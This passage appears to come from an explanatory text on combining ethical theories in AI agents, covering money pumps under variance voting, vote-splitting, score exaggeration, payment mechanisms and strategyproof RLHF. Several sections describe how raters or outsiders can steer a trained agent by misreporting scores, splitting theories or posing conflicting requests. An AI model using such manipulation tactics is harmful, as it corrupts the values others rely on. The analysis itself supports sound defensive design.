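This kind of disagreement makes it hard to build a consistent group decision-maker. Mongin discusses a theorem about an observer who maximizes expected utility and tries to respect every strict preference that all members of a group share. If the members differ in both their beliefs and their values, then under some technical conditions the observer has to adopt one member's beliefs or one member's values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also attributes similar results to spurious unanimity, in cases where people's beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities.

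As a possible remedy, Mongin considers treating agreement as binding only when people agree about both what is likely and what is good. The robot's two theories meet this condition because they use the same forecast and both rank saving the insulin higher if the blockade lasts, so spurious unanimity doesn't excuse the robot.

Mongin doesn't think the remedy is fully adequate, because even people who agree about probabilities can all be wrong in a way that an observer can detect. In his example, two people each draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls, and neither sees the other's draw. Each then tells an observer whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew black. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is even. The observer is right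 to overrule them because he has information that neither of them has.

When an agent uses one set of forecasts for all its ethical theories, their agreement can't rest on conflicting beliefs. A reward model fitted to people's choices can't rule this out, because choices based on conflicting beliefs can look the same as genuine agreement. Suppose half the raters want a strong sleeping pill and believe a certain pill is strong, while the other half want a mild one and believe the same pill is mild. They all choose the reply that recommends it, so the reward model gives that reply a high score, although half the raters would change their minds if they knew how strong the pill was.

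### Preferences that run in a circle

A series of trades can also lead an agent to reject an option that all its theories prefer. Suppose the agent owns item A and has equal credence in three theories that rank items A, B and C. Theory 1 ranks them A, B, C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Theory 2 ranks them B, C, A, and theory 3 ranks them C, A, B, with the same spacing between scores.

The agent uses variance voting and rescales the scores separately for each pair of options it has to choose between. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote. Theories 1 and 3 prefer A to B, theories 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and theories 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

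A trader now offers the agent three swaps in turn, each for a fee that costs 0.1 points on every theory.

| What the agent owns | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theories in favor of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| C, after one fee | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2 and 3 |
| B, after two fees | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| A, after three fees | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1 and 3 |

The agent accepts every swap and ends up with the item it started with, minus three fees. All three theories rank this outcome below keeping A, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call an agent that can be exploited like this a money pump.

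If the agent had seen A and "A minus three fees" side by side, it would have chosen A. Variance voting never selects a dominated action in a single decision, so a designer who tested the agent one decision at a time would find nothing wrong. But every swap gives two theories 0.9 points each and takes 2.1 points from the third. Rescaling each pair of options separately hides the size of that loss.

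Fixing the scale in advance prevents this. The three theories have the same spread over A, B and C, so the agent can add their scores. A totals 3 points and C totals 2.7, so the agent refuses to swap A for C. With fixed positive weights, each outcome has one total, and the agent accepts a trade only if the total doesn't fall. It therefore can't end up with something that every theory ranks below what it started with. Ecoffet and Lehman's version of variance voting uses one measure of spread per theory for all states, which gives the same protection once training ends and the measure stops changing.

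Majority cycles require at least three theories. They can't occur if one theory has more than half the credence, unless that theory is indifferent between some of the options. If three equally weighted theories each ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18. Real theories don't rank options at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often cycles would occur in practice.

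### When the agent sees the trades coming

A simple response is that the agent should look ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that this defeats the usual sequence of trades. An agent that owns C can predict that if it swaps C for B, it will then pay to swap B for A and end up with A minus three fees. Theories 2 and 3 rank keeping C above that outcome, so the agent keeps C. It has paid one fee for something that two of its three theories rank above A. Q-values learned by Sarsa provide this sort of foresight because they reflect what the combined agent will actually do next.

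But Gustafsson describes another sequence, the Upfront Money Pump, that works even against an agent with foresight. The agent owns A and may get three offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

1. Pay a fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent reasons backwards from the third offer, which it would accept because theories 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Declining the second offer would therefore lead to C, and theories 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so it would accept the second offer. Declining the first offer would then lead to B. Theories 1 and 3 prefer A minus a fee to B, so the agent pays the fee, even though it could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

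With these scores, the agent would pay any fee of less than one point, which is half the difference between each theory's scores for its best and worst items. Careful forecasting doesn't help, because an agent that predicted its own behavior less accurately might have kept A for free.

Someone could object that paying is sensible, since the agent can't force its future self to decline the later offers. Gustafsson accepts that the first choice seems rational given the agent's preferences, but argues that the preferences themselves are at fault, because their circular structure makes it impossible to decline all the offers.

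### Replies from defenders of menu dependence

Some people defend choices that depend on which other options are available. Gustafsson discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But they would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences look circular, but they aren't if we treat staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering as separate outcomes.

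Gustafsson replies that we should count two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise a defender could explain away any inconsistency by describing the outcomes in more detail. In Broome's example, cowardice is the difference that matters, so we should compare staying at home as a coward with staying at home without being one.

This defense doesn't help the agent with three theories. Each theory gives A the same value whatever else is on offer, and the agent's circular preferences come entirely from rescaling the scores for each pair. If cowardice did count as bad under one of the theories, the designer could lower that theory's score for staying at home when doing so would be cowardly. An agent with fixed weights could take this into account without having circular preferences.

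A reply in the forum discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* suggests that an agent that keeps paying to go around a circle may like a history of the world in which it does so. Its preferences over whole histories would then be consistent, and the trader would be selling it something it wants. That could be true of some agents, but in the example above, all three theories score the fees as a loss and none gives any points for trading.

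The agent could also refuse any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list of possible results. Gustafsson calls this self-regulation. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent would never pick A minus a fee from a list that included A, so it would turn down the first offer. Gustafsson responds to this defense partly with another sequence of offers, which we can adapt to the three theories.

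Suppose the agent has a lottery ticket that gives it A, B or C with equal chances. The ticket's expected value is 1 point under each theory. After the draw, a trader will offer to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B, for two fees. Whatever the prize is, the swap will be better under two theories, so the agent will accept. With the swaps, the agent is still equally likely to end up with each item, but it pays two fees, so the expected value falls to 0.8 points under each theory. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the swaps for one fee, which would leave an expected value of 0.9 points.

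The agent pays, and under all three theories it should, given what it would otherwise do. But it could have kept the ticket and declined the swap, for an expected score of 1 point. Self-regulation doesn't rule out paying, because every option at the start leads to a result the agent would not have picked from the full list.

Or the agent could decide at the start to decline every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson also rejects this approach. Sticking to a plan is easier for a machine than for a person, since developers can train an agent on the results of whole sequences of choices. But the agent would have to ignore its own voting rule each time a majority of its theories favored a swap.

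A more practical reply is that such traders are rare. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on who they happen to meet. A designer has more reason to care how likely an agent is to meet one. An agent that sorts photographs may never be offered a trade, while one that buys and sells on a user's behalf could receive thousands of offers, some from programs that search for exactly this weakness.

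### Splitting a theory in two

The people who supply an agent's values may also influence its choices in ways the designer didn't intend. For example, they could divide a theory into several versions. This can work if theories with more credence get bigger voting budgets and casting n votes uses n² units of the budget. In the trolley example used earlier to reject such budgets, switching wins with 55 percent of the vote, but doing nothing wins with 54 percent once deontology is split into two versions.

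Dividing a theory into n equal versions multiplies its total vote by the square root of n. A theory with 10 percent of the credence could therefore outvote one with 90 percent if its supporters split it into ten equal versions. The other side could do the same, and the result would then depend on how many versions each side created.

Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy is to multiply votes by credence instead, which works only if the credences of a divided theory's versions still add up to the theory's original credence. Plain reward averaging can have the same problem if the designer gives every theory on a list equal weight. With five theories, each has 20 percent of the weight. If someone persuades the designer to add a second version of one theory, the two versions together have 33 percent.

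### Exaggerating on purpose

Supporters of a theory can also misstate its scores. Variance voting removes the advantage of multiplying every score by ten, but supporters can still gain by exaggerating a single score.

Suppose an agent has 55 percent credence in deontology and 45 percent in utilitarianism, and faces the double trolley problem with five people on the track. A supporter of deontology supplies that theory's scores and wants the agent to do nothing. In the table, variance voting uses the spread of scores from this decision alone.

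| Scores reported for deontology (push, switch, do nothing) | Choice under reward averaging | Choice under variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −1, 0 (honest) | switch | switch |
| −40, −10, 0 | do nothing | switch |
| −4, −3, 0 | do nothing | do nothing |

In the last row, the supporter makes the compromise look nearly as bad as the worst option, so the vote against switching is strong enough to defeat it. A designer could detect the tenfold increase by checking the scale, but would have to know a lot about deontology to see that −3 was too low.

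Exaggeration can also backfire. If the credences are equal and the supporter reports that switching is as bad as pushing, scoring both at −4, variance voting selects pushing. The exaggerated report puts so much of the theory's influence into opposing switching that too little is left to block pushing, the theory's lowest-ranked option.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories aren't agents, which is a fair defense for one person thinking through her own moral doubts. That defense doesn't cover a company that asks outside groups to write the theories' scores, or one that learns them from paid raters. Even a designer working alone may be tempted to adjust a theory's scores until the agent does what the designer already wanted.

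### Paying for honesty

In economics, one standard way to remove the incentive to misreport is to charge each participant for the loss its report causes the others.

Suppose three groups are paying for an assistant whose replies can be detailed or brief. Group 1 would gain 10 points from detailed replies, while groups 2 and 3 would gain 6 and 7 from brief ones. If everyone is honest, brief replies win by 13 to 10. Group 1 could win by claiming that detailed replies are worth 20 points to it. But it would then owe 13, the amount the other groups lost, for something worth only 10 to it, so it does better by telling the truth.

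*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) analyzes incentives when a developer combines several groups' reward models. Training maximizes the groups' weighted total, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In practice, the developer knows each reward model only approximately. The paper proves that small errors create only a small incentive for a group to lie about its reward model. If the error in a group's value is at most ε and the group has weight w, the group can gain at most 2wε on average by lying. With a weight of 0.2 and an error of up to 0.5, that is at most 0.2 points.

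Charging for influence has drawbacks. Even when everyone is honest, groups 2 and 3 in the example above would owe 3 and 4 points, because each changes the result. The method also requires people to express what they value in money, which favors people with more money. It also doesn't stop a group from pretending to be two. If group 1 registered under two names and claimed 20 points under each, detailed replies would win 40 to 13. Group 1 would owe nothing under either name, because removing one of them would leave the result unchanged.

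Payments also make little sense for ethical theories, because a theory cannot own money or benefit from a lie. A designer who worries that a theory's scores are biased would need independent people to check them.

### Honest reports without payment

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the raters who train language models try to sway the result. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences. Existing methods of training on human feedback are not strategyproof, and the paper shows that a single dishonest rater can be enough to make the trained agent's policy substantially worse for the group.

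If a method averages raters' answers, a rater can pull the result toward what they want by exaggerating. Suppose three raters want an assistant's caution, on a scale from 0 to 10, to be 2, 5 and 6. The average is 4.33. If the third rater says 10 instead of 6, the average rises to 5.67, much closer to the 6 they want. The median, the middle of the three answers, is 5 in both cases. The first rater can't lower it either, because any answer below 5 leaves the median at 5.

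Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a pessimistic, median-based method. In this field, "pessimistic" usually means giving a policy a low estimate when there is little data about it. If the data cover the relevant behavior well enough, the method is approximately strategyproof, and its results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and samples grow.

Full strategyproofness can greatly reduce performance. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k raters performs k times worse than the best policy. With ten raters, for example, a strategyproof method might earn only 10 points where the best policy would earn 100.

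The trade-off also affects stakes sensitivity. People have a reason to exaggerate if an agent gives them more influence when they report higher stakes, but an agent that ignores the strength of their preferences can't protect someone who has a lot to lose. A designer who writes all the scores can avoid this risk and still make the agent sensitive to stakes. One who relies on other people's reports has to decide how much manipulation to accept for that sensitivity.

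Outsiders can sometimes influence an agent without supplying any of its values. With variance voting, they could add an option that nobody wants, like the doomsday action. With Nash voting, they might create situations that drain one theory's budget. They can also give a language model requests where satisfying one trained goal means sacrificing another.
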